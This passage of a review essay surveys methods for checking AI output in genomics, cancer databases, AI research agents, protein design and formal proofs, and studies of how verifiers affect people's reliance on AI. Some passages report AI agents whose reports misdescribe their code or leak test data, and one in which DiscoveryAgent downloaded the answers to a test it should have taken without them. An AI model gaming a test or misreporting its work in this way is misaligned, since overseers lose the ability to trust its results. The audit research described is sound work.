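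An automated verifier could screen the recommendations that no doctor sees, but it would miss some of the wrong ones. The sample that a doctor reviews would therefore have to include recommendations that passed the check, where the missed errors would be, as well as those that failed it.

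## Checking AI output in science

A scientific result usually holds for particular cells or patients and a particular method, unlike the dosing rule on the apixaban label, which applies to every patient who meets its conditions. A claim that leaves out these details can be wrong even if it repeats a paper's main finding. For example, a drug that shrinks tumours with one mutation may do nothing for tumours with another mutation in the same gene. The evidence may also be in a database, a table or the output of a program, where a verifier that reads only prose will not find it. And often no source yet contains the predictions scientists want most.

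### A verifier for gene and variant claims

Biologists keep catalogues of genetic variants, the places where people's DNA differs. One catalogue, dbSNP, has more than 1.2 billion entries, each with an identifier made of "rs" followed by a number. No language model can reliably reproduce all these identifiers from memory, and an identifier with one wrong digit looks as plausible as the right one.

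Sokolova, Kosenkov and colleagues (2025), in *An Evidence-Grounded Research Assistant for Functional Genomics and Drug Target Assessment*, describe Alvessa, a system that checks identifiers separately. It answers a question in six steps:

1. It finds the genes, variants and drugs that the question mentions.
2. A language model chooses which databases and tools to query, from a fixed set that the developers have already tested.
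3. A language model writes an answer from the results and cites a record for every factual claim.
4. A program checks each statement by rule. The statement fails if it contains an identifier that is missing from the cited text, or if it cites a record that doesn't exist.
5. A language model compares each statement with the cited text and labels it supported, partially supported or unsupported. Two more labels separate acceptable speculation from speculation that goes too far.
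6. Alvessa combines the results. Failing either check is enough for a statement to lose its "supported" label. If 30% or more of the statements are unsupported, the whole answer fails, and the writing model tries again with the verifier's comments.

The rule in step 4 is exact and takes little compute, but it can't detect a real identifier in the wrong place. If a record lists two variants and the answer swaps them, both identifiers still appear in the cited text, so only the language model could detect the error. An answer can also pass with two unsupported statements out of ten, although users can see the verdict on each statement.

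To test the verifier, Sokolova and colleagues had another model read the cited evidence and then plant errors in Alvessa's answers. The verifier caught all the wrong identifiers and direct contradictions, and about 92% of both the wrong numbers and the overstatements. Without access to the evidence, it caught 61% of the wrong identifiers and only 13% of the wrong numbers. The main results don't include specificity, so it is unclear how often the verifier would flag correct statements. The planted errors were designed to conflict with the cited records, so the test didn't cover errors in the records themselves, which the verifier would miss.

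The choice of database can matter as much as the check. On 720 multiple-choice questions about genomics, Alvessa scored 96% with its verifier switched off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54% without web search and 52% with it.

In another comparison, Alvessa and ChatGPT 5.1 had to find places on two proteins, SMAD2 and SMAD3, where a drug could form a permanent bond. ChatGPT suggested several places on both proteins, based on papers about other chemical changes there. The papers were relevant but did not support its claim. Alvessa looked up experiments that had measured such bonds directly, and found two suitable places on SMAD2 and none on SMAD3. The lack of a recorded bond on SMAD3 doesn't prove that none is possible, because the experiments may have missed one.

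### Claims about cancer variants

CIViC is a public database of what cancer mutations mean for patients, such as whether a mutation makes a tumour respond to a drug. Anyone can submit an entry, and a small team of editors reviews the submissions. To speed up their reviews, Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues built a test set called CIViC-Fact and a verifier that compares each entry with the paper it cites (*Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, 2025).

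An entry combines several conditions, including the variant, cancer type, therapy and effect, and all of them have to match the paper. Test sets such as SciFact rely mainly on abstracts, but 61% of CIViC's claims depend on results or tables that the abstract leaves out. The verifier therefore splits the full paper into passages of 1,000 characters, selects the five most relevant, and labels the claim supported, refuted or undecided.

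After training on CIViC-Fact, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, chose the right label 89% of the time, and 85% when it worked from passages retrieved by software. Without such training, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 scored 74% and 72% on evidence selected by people. These models are old, and the researchers had them give a label before any explanation, which may have lowered their scores.

Experts who labeled the same claims agreed with one another only 78% of the time. Software had altered or invented more than half of the test claims, for example by replacing a disease with a broader term. A model trained on thousands of such changes can learn to recognise them, while an expert has to judge whether the broader term matters, so the comparison doesn't show that the small model is better than an expert.

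Reisle and colleagues ran the trained model three times on each of 1,431 real entries and flagged any entry that got an unexpected label at least once. They reviewed 90 entries chosen at random. Of the 14 that the model had flagged, 4 were wrong (29%), compared with 3 of the 76 it had passed (4%). They estimate that editors could find 57% of all errors by reviewing the 16% of entries that were flagged.

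The verifier's 57% sensitivity means it detected four of seven errors, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 20% to 90%. A larger review of flagged entries gives firmer evidence that the flags are useful. Of 245 flagged entries that an expert could assess, 91 needed changes or had already been rejected or marked for revision.

Many of the errors were in the name of the disease. One entry had "breast cancer" instead of the more specific "breast ductal carcinoma". Other entries had become outdated when CIViC introduced a way to record combinations of mutations. Only about a quarter of the 66 errors the researchers classified were plain mistakes, such as naming colorectal cancer when the paper was about melanoma.

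The models' explanations were less reliable than their labels. GPT-4.1 did best, but 14% of its explanations had major faults. In one, it wrote that a study had tested ibuprofen, which was in the claim but not among the study's treatments. Gemini 2.5 did better with a paper that called a variant S80I in one place and S80N elsewhere, working out from the genetic code that S80N was right.

### Searching only when the evidence is unclear

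CIViC specifies which paper to check, but one paper may not be enough to confirm or refute a claim. Searching the web for every claim is slow and can bring in poor evidence. Vinod and Erk's *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (April 2026) describes a method that searches the web only when the verifier has low confidence after checking a claim against a given document.

The method splits a claim into facts of at most 25 words and finds the best-matching passage of about 420 characters for each. A small verifier, MiniCheck-7B, estimates the probability p that the passage supports the fact:

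- If p is 0.80 or more, the fact counts as supported.
- If p is 0.25 or less, it counts as refuted.
- If p is in between, the method searches approved sites such as PubMed and the US National Institutes of Health, adds what it finds to the passage, and computes p again.

A language model then uses the document and the verdicts to judge the whole claim. If the web evidence conflicts with the document, the verdict is "not enough information". This is sensible in science, where two sound studies can disagree because they used different methods or studied different patients.

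The lower threshold is a weakness because a low p means only that the passage doesn't support the fact, not that it contradicts it. Suppose a paper reports that a drug killed cancer cells in a dish, and the claim is that it also worked in mice. If the paper doesn't mention mice, p may be close to zero. The method would then label the fact about mice refuted without searching, although the language model at the end might detect the mistake.

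On 300 biomedical claims, the method had an F1 score of 66.7%, compared with 62.0% without web search and 60.3% without splitting claims into facts. GPT-5 Mini with ordinary web search scored 65.8%, but the difference is too small to mean much with 300 claims. The method's main advantage is probably cost, since it searched for only a minority of the facts.

### Auditing AI research agents

Some AI systems now carry out whole research projects. Kosmos, which the company Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025, takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Each statement in its reports links to a paper or to the code behind a result.

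Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had scientists check 102 statements from three reports. The percentages they report imply these counts:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Findings from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The scientists tried to reproduce each result or find support for it themselves, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos cited. The figures therefore measure whether the statements are accurate, not whether the links support them. A typical Kosmos discovery rests on about 25 claims, so at the overall rate about five would be wrong.

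Synthesis statements did worst, although with only 19 of them the true rate could be from about a third to 80%. These statements are also the hardest to check against a source, because they go beyond what any single paper or analysis shows. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically important ones. They also note that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

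#### Comparing a discovery with chance

A reproducible result can still mean little. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation by comparing them with random genes. One was that the activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation. In data from four cell lines, the correlation was weak and in the wrong direction, and 76% of random five-gene sets had a correlation at least as strong. They therefore rejected the hypothesis, although four cell lines are too few to show much either way.

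A second hypothesis named two genes, OGT and CDO1. OGT did no better than many random genes. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 with part of the radiation response across 16 cell lines, and only 0.39% of random genes matched it. A third hypothesis, about 12 genes that predict the return of prostate cancer, gave mixed results.

Nusrat and Nusrat describe CDO1 as well supported, but their test used the same data in which Kosmos had found the gene. In a dataset of 20,000 genes, about 78 would pass a threshold of 0.39%. If Kosmos picked CDO1 because its correlation stood out, the test mostly confirms that it stood out. Data from other cell lines would be stronger evidence.

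#### Checking reports against their code

When an AI agent writes both a program and a paper about it, software can compare the two. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for reports by agents that try to improve machine-learning models. They started with 188 projects and set aside 92, mostly because data or trained models were unavailable.

People found that 28 of the remaining 96 reports did not match their code. In ten, the code used a substantially different method from the one reported. In seven, test data or answers had leaked into model development, which can make a model's results look better than they are.

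Only 33 projects reproduced their reported numbers, and eight of those had code that did not follow the method described in the report. Rerunning the code would not have revealed the mismatch, because the code did produce the reported numbers. Conversely, one project fell short of its reported score because a file that should have held a trained model contained a web page, so the failed rerun did not show that the reported score was false.

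Shen and colleagues' automated auditor, ReAgent, reads the code and then runs it. It reached the right verdict on both parts for 71% of projects, compared with 35% for OpenAI's Codex, a general coding agent. The reported scores imply that, when reading the code, ReAgent flagged 23 of the 28 mismatched reports but also 16 of the 68 sound ones, so about four in ten of its flags were false alarms.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (February 2026) counts a research agent as auditable only if reviewers can check its claims with far less effort than the research took, and without rerunning the experiments. This would make audits feasible, but reviewers can't establish by reading alone that a program produces the numbers in a report. A practical compromise would be to read everything and rerun the few experiments on which the main conclusions depend.

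#### What the auditor can see

An auditor's accuracy depends heavily on the records an agent keeps. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that saves every query, result and version of its code. The researchers took 50 claims from the agent's report on classifying stars, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked an auditing model to find the altered ones. The auditor's F1 score was 0.965 with the agent's records and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.667, and a score as low as 0.268 is possible only if the auditor missed most of the altered claims.

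Auditors did worse with the records of Kosmos and a coding agent, even though the records contained the evidence. The researchers changed the coverage for one type of measurement in Kosmos's report from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary didn't include the true figure and only cited another file that did.

Human reviewers also found more errors when they had the agent's saved records and an auditing model. Eight reviewers each had an hour to find planted errors in an AI-written paper. The four who had only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25, while the four who also had the records and the auditing model found an average of 3.5. The groups were small, and the study doesn't separate the benefit of the records from that of the auditing model.

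One reviewer's auditing model also found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the answers to a test it was supposed to take without them. The researchers blocked access to the answers and restarted the work from the last version saved before the download. Queen and colleagues stress that their results measure how well auditors find errors in the records, not whether the science is right.

### Where experiment has to take over

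An agent can describe its methods accurately and cite its sources correctly but still make a false prediction. OpenAI published results of this kind on 24 November 2026 in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. Its GPT-6.2 model designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised programs then supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and selected candidates for the laboratory.

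*OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 35 of the 322 designs the laboratory tested (10.9%) showed evidence of binding, with at least one for every target. It compares this rate with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, but some targets can be easier to bind than others.

As with a forecast about a patient, a verifier could have checked only the facts behind each design, such as the published structure of its target. Those facts could all be correct for both the 35 designs that showed binding and the 287 that did not.

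The model succeeded much more often when it started from proteins already known to bind. It rewrote the binding regions of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new versions bound their targets (70%). For fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, 179 of 272 redesigned versions could still bind (66%). Existing evidence is less useful for judging whether a design will work when the design is further from known examples.

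An 11% success rate can be useful in a laboratory that can test many designs at once, though it would be unacceptable for drug doses. If each design had an independent 10.9% chance of binding, testing 26 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds. The success rate varies by target, so a difficult target would need more tests.

Laboratory tests can also be wrong. If this test wrongly detected binding in 1% of the designs that don't bind, about three of the 35 successes would be false. A protein that binds its target may still fail as a medicine, so separate experiments are needed to show that it works as one.

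### What a correct proof can leave out

Mathematicians and theoretical physicists don't need a laboratory to confirm a proof. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. Five physicists and mathematicians formed a committee, chaired by the physicist David Gross, to examine the proof.

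OpenAI's proof was in Lean, so software could check every inference. In its statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee explains that the harder question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". Earlier that month, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

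The theorem OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak because it did not establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

The committee accepted the proof but also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on. Lean cannot detect missing credit because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

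Other software could help identify earlier work that a proof should credit. A search might find older papers that contain the same construction, and training-data attribution might suggest which ones influenced the model. But mathematicians normally credit earlier work even if they rediscovered its results independently, so a paper may deserve credit even if the model did not depend on it. Somebody still has to judge whether two arguments share an important idea. Missing credit also makes a proof harder to understand, since readers don't learn where the ideas are explained.

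On the same day, the committee released OpenAI's remaining material and marked each item as unassessed. This keeps readers from assuming that the committee's approval of one proof covers the others.

### Whether the model works as the world does

Scientists also use AI models to learn how something works. They train a model to predict an outcome, find out which inputs it relies on, and treat those inputs as clues to the cause. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference has a gap that better models and better explanations can't close:

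1. A test of reliability compares the model's predictions with what happens in the world.
2. A test of faithfulness compares an explanation with the model.
3. Neither test compares how the model reaches its results with how the world produces them.
4. A model can make the right predictions by a different route from the one the world takes.
5. Therefore a reliable model with a faithful explanation does not, by itself, show how the world works.

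Even perfect scores for a model's predictions and explanations would not show that the explanations describe the system being predicted. Suppose a machine adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, one at a time, and a model predicts the total as n(n + 1) ÷ 2. The prediction is right for every n, and a faithful explanation would be that the model multiplies two numbers and halves the result. That explanation does not describe the machine, which never multiplies anything.

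Oh and Jin accept using such models for prediction, and agree with the philosopher Juan Durán that a good record can justify trusting a model's output regardless of how the model works inside. They also accept a weaker use of explanations, defended by the philosopher Emily Sullivan, to suggest how something might work. But they argue that scientists still need other evidence, such as an established theory, to tell a promising hypothesis from a pattern that just happens to predict well.

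Some tests of reliability reveal how the world works. Suppose a formula predicts the total an adding machine will give. If we make the machine skip the number 3, its total falls by 3, but the formula still gives the old total. A model that correctly predicted the effects of many such changes would have to capture something about how the total depends on the machine's parts. Oh and Jin include such "what if" relations in their definition of structure, so a model that reliably predicts them is right about part of the structure.

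Oh and Jin treat interventions as evidence from outside the two tests, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as "reliability". The reply refutes the broad claim that no amount of predictive success could reveal structure, but it does not apply to the many models that scientists have tested only on observations. Testing on interventions also would not always identify the intermediate steps, since two mechanisms can respond in the same way to every change tried so far.

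Kosmos's finding about the gene CDO1 still lacks a causal test. The gene's activity before radiation correlates with how some breast cancer cells respond, so a model could use it to make good predictions, and a faithful explanation of those predictions would name it. But CDO1 might only accompany the real cause. To find out, researchers could switch the gene off in some of the cells, irradiate them all, and see whether the two groups respond differently.

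## Whether checks help people decide when to rely on AI

After most of these checks, a person sees the result and decides whether to use the answer. A verifier that catches half of a model's errors doesn't help a patient if the doctor ignores its warnings, and it may do harm if the doctor stops reading the answers that pass. Researchers therefore have to test how checks affect people's decisions as well as how accurately they assess claims.

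### What counts as appropriate reliance

By the usual definition, people rely appropriately on an AI system if they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Sun distinguishes reliance from trust, which is a willingness to give the system the benefit of the doubt.

Explanations or citations that make every answer more convincing can raise trust without improving reliance. Suppose a doctor accepts 70% of an AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If explanations raise these figures to 90% and 60%, the doctor trusts the system more but is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

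Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that the usual definition of appropriate reliance depends on the outcome. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, following the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They prefer to call reliance appropriate if the person follows the AI whenever it is more likely to be right, given what the person knows at the time.

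### The cost of checking

Fok and Weld's main argument concerns when explanations improve decisions. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who always follows the AI can do no better than the AI.
2. To do better, the person has to catch some of its errors without rejecting too many right answers.
3. This requires a way to check a particular answer that takes less effort than working it out from scratch.
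4. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which doesn't show whether the answer is right.
5. Therefore explanations help people outperform the AI mainly when they make its answers easier to verify.

If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence stating this in a trusted source, the reader can confirm the answer at once. But if it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review to check the classification.

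Fok and Weld compiled results for 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of the tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This also happened in three of the other 24 tasks, but in those three, a recommendation with a confidence score achieved it without any explanation. The pattern fits the theory well, although Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known.

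Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In five experiments, 731 online participants solved mazes with a simulated AI that suggested the wrong exit 20% of the time.

Drawing the AI's path on the maze made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in large ones. The effect in large mazes was 1.74, probably in log-odds, which would mean the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about six times higher without the path. Written directions ("left, up, right") took more effort to follow and worked no better than no explanation. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

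In the version that made errors most obvious, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But every wrong path in these experiments crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the error. A language model's explanation for a wrong dose may contain no such visible mistake.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

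Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested what happens when people use a language model as a fact-checker. Eighty online participants each judged 20 claims that crowdworkers had written to be hard to verify. For each claim, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) read ten Wikipedia passages and gave a verdict with a short explanation. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time. Different groups saw different kinds of help:

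| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| The ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| The passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with the verdict and explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), and took 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people were less accurate with its explanation than with no help. Adding the passages did not significantly improve their accuracy, even though people spent 2.7 minutes on each claim.

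Whether explanations or passages help more depends on the verifier's accuracy. If the rates in the table stayed the same, explanations would lead to more correct decisions whenever the verifier was right more than about 70% of the time. With a verifier that was right 95% of the time, people would be right 84% of the time with explanations and 78% with passages. They would still catch fewer of the verifier's mistakes with explanations than with passages.

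Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of explanations and source links. They gave 308 US adults difficult questions along with AI answers, half of them wrong, prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity in 2024. The figures show how often people gave the same answer as the AI:

| What came with the answer | AI was right | AI was wrong |
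|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, while links alone helped them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When people saw both explanations and links, as they do with many chatbots, they accepted wrong answers about as often as when they saw neither. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

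Most participants (189) never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. Some of this difference may exist because people who open links differ in other ways from those who don't.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar result when people checked AI answers against a document. Retrieved passages and AI explanations both saved time compared with the full document, but explanations made people worse at detecting wrong answers. The study recommends passages for simple checks and suggests that the full document may be better for complex ones.

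### Physicians with cited answers

The most direct recent evidence from clinicians comes from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with CORA, a system that retrieves passages from guidelines and a textbook and cites them in its answer. The physicians rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

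Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. To measure reliance, Chanda and colleagues looked at cases where either the physician or CORA had been right at first, but not both:

adoption = switches to CORA's right answer ÷ cases where only CORA was right

resistance = right answers the physician kept ÷ cases where only the physician was right

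Both rates were about 64%, but they varied greatly with how the physicians rated the citations:

| Physician's view of the citations | Adoption | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues see a safety risk in this, because a citation on the right topic can make a wrong answer look well supported. But by Fok and Weld's preferred definition, the physicians' behaviour was more sensible than it looks. Among these cases, when a citation seemed supportive, CORA, not the physician, was right 84% of the time (121 of 144), so switching was likely to give the right answer. Even when no citation seemed supportive, CORA was right in 50 of 75 cases, yet the physicians usually kept their own answers.

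The study's figures imply that CORA answered 168 of 192 questions correctly (87.5%) in the subset that three physicians each rated, more than the physicians did with its help. They would therefore have scored higher by following CORA more often. But they didn't know how accurate it was, and a higher average score wouldn't help a patient whose doctor had abandoned the right diagnosis to follow CORA.

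The resistance figures come from only 48 decisions. The researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so a physician who already found an answer convincing may have rated its citations more generously. The study also had no group that saw no citations, and none that simply reconsidered its answers, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the citations. CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, which is well behind the best current models.

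### How doctors say they check AI answers

Doctors who use chatbots at work mostly do the checking themselves. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainees in general practice in Germany, 15 of whom used AI at least several times a week. The trainees described four main ways of checking an answer:

- Twelve compared it with guidelines or standard reference works.
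- Nine judged it by their own medical knowledge.
- Six looked at the sources the AI gave.
- Six questioned the AI further.

*Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (Super, Bawa and Asan, 2026) reports similar accounts from 15 primary care doctors in the United States and the Netherlands. One doctor described consulting a guidebook after a model suggested a rare disease. Both studies are small and record what doctors say they do, which may differ from what they do when they are busy.

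Comparing an answer with a guideline is probably the strongest of these methods, because the guideline doesn't share the model's mistakes, but the comparison takes up some of the time that the AI saves. Looking at the sources can reveal an unreliable one, as when a Dutch doctor became suspicious of a website that a model cited, but it doesn't show whether a reliable source supports the claim. Questioning the model is weaker still. In the isotretinoin case described earlier, GPT-4o missed a contradiction in its own advice even when told to look for one.

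Nine of the German trainees also used AI to confirm a judgment they had already made. One described a "false sense of security" when the AI's answer matched their own. If the doctor's question reveals the suspected diagnosis, the model may just be repeating it.

Judging an answer by one's own knowledge is circular, as another trainee recognised: "to notice that it's wrong, I have to have a certain amount of knowledge". Seven trainees thought that general practitioners were especially open to influence, because they cover a broad field and often have no colleague nearby to ask. General practitioners find AI useful for the same reasons, so the doctors who most need help with a question are also the least able to tell when the AI is wrong.

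A good check can help people decide when to rely on AI, because following evidence often takes less knowledge than finding the answer. A doctor who has never prescribed apixaban can read the dosing rule and compare it with the patient's age and weight. But a doctor who doesn't know that ketoconazole interacts with apixaban has no reason to look for a warning about it, so the software would have to show the warning unprompted.

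### Ways of showing the result

**A verdict** is the quickest result to read. Google's Gemini app, for example, can mark accurate claims in green and dubious ones in red. Si and colleagues ran the closest test of a verdict, although they paired it with an explanation. The combination saved time and helped people when the verdict was right, but misled them when it was wrong.

Highlighted passages give readers something to check. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students verified answers faster when the model had highlighted the facts it used. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to data analysis. In its example, a chatbot reports that 31.3% of users left an online shop between filling a cart and checking out. Hovering over the number shows that 67.3% of South African mobile visitors filled a cart and 36% reached the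 checkout. The 31.3% is therefore a share of all these visitors, and nearly half of those who filled a cart left before checking out.

Law and colleagues tested this display in two experiments with 90 people each. When every claim was right, people rated them more accurate with the display than with no explanation. When some claims were wrong, people rated the wrong ones less accurate with the display than with program code or no explanation. This pattern is desirable, but the experiments measured people's ratings rather than their decisions.

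*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes a study in which highlighting the parts a model was unsure of reduced overreliance but also made people reject more right answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found a similar tendency, and a plain, permanent disclaimer worked better on logic questions. When people in the 2024 study estimated numbers from images, none of the methods tested improved appropriate reliance.

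A score is compact but can hide the claim that matters. *FACTS & EVIDENCE* (Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that scores each sentence by the share of retrieved evidence that supports its claims, and colours the sentence green at 60% or above. As with FActScore, correct claims can outweigh a wrong dose. Suppose a sentence gives the apixaban patient's age, weight and dose, and the tool retrieves equal amounts of evidence for each. If only the dose lacks support, the sentence scores 67% and turns green. Users can open the verdict on each claim, but they have less reason to do so when the sentence is green. Boonsanong and colleagues tested the tool's accuracy on a dataset but did not test whether the display helped people. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations helped people judge when to trust an AI mainly when the explanations came with suitable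 confidence information.

**A list of unresolved claims** would show the reader what the software could not confirm. For the apixaban patient, it might have two items: the recorded weight is a year old, and nobody has checked for interacting drugs. No published experiment seems to have tested such a list. The closest evidence comes from displays or answers that made an error easy to see, such as the blue path in the mazes. In Kim and colleagues' study, people accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it didn't.

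Such a list could also backfire. Too many false alarms might lead doctors to reject right answers or ignore the list. An empty list might look like approval, even though verifiers miss many errors. Chanda and colleagues propose experiments that pair right and wrong answers with evidence that supports them, merely matches their topic or contradicts them. Researchers could test all four displays by randomly assigning them to clinicians and measuring adoption, resistance and decision time.
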